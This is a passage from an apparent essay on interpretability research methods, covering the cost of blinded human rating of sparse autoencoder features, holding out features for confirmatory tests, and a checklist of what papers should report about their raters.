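If raters spend one or two minutes per item, as they did in the SoLU study, each person will need two to four hours to rate 120 items. At $15 an hour for non-experts and an assumed $60 for experts, the ratings would cost roughly $3,000 to $6,000. That is less than the $12,000 for the 2023 study of units in nine image models, but recruiting 21 suitable experts could be a bigger obstacle than the cost. The team must also train an SAE on a random network. Because false labels deceive raters, raters should agree beforehand that the researchers will withhold some details, and should get a full explanation afterwards.

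It would be too much to expect all this from every paper that introduces an SAE. One group could run the full experiment to find out whether labels affect ratings, and other teams could use the easier parts, such as unlabeled features, outside raters and a few shuffled decoys.

Researchers may also object that they need to work unblinded to make discoveries. Someone trying to work out what a strange feature does needs to know its layer, look at related features and follow hunches. Blind raters with a fixed rubric would probably never have found the neuron that tracks columns in text tables. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for much stricter testing but exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses.

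This is a good reason to let researchers explore freely, but not to treat what they find as test results. A team can set aside a random half of an SAE's features, explore the other half freely, and then write down its claim and rubric. Blind raters then judge the half that nobody has examined. This still leaves plenty to explore because SAEs often have many thousands of features. For a claim about one special feature, the team can instead hold out new texts, including some that fit the proposed label and some that only look similar.

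In the study of automated scoring, Chen found one of the mark-counting rules while exploring stored results, then preregistered a test of the unchanged rule on new features. Its balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.905 to 0.902, although rules found after seeing the data often do worse on new data. Chen also marks every analysis chosen after seeing the data, so readers can tell the explorations from the tests.

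### What to report about raters

For years, medical journals have expected researchers to report blinding, but the details are often missing. About half of the trials that Kahan and colleagues reviewed didn't say whether the assessors were blind, and 18% didn't say who the assessors were. In O'Keeffe's more recent review of psychological treatments, 44 of 52 trials reported blind assessors, but only 27 of the 44 explained how they kept the assessors blind.

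A paper that relies on interpretability ratings should report:

- how many people rated the items, how the team recruited them and what it paid them;
- what they knew about neural networks, the features' subject matter and the methods under comparison;
- whether any of them were authors, had helped to develop a method or worked closely with someone who had;
- the full instructions, rubric and practice items, and when the team settled them;
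- what the team hid from the raters, how it did so and how well they could guess it;
- how the team chose the features and examples, and how many people rated each one;
- whether raters worked alone, how well they agreed and how often they gave high scores to decoys;
- whom the team excluded, whether it made that decision before seeing the results, and what the results are with everyone included.

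The team should also publish the individual ratings with an anonymous code for each rater. Other researchers could then check whether a lead comes from most raters or from one unusually enthusiastic person.
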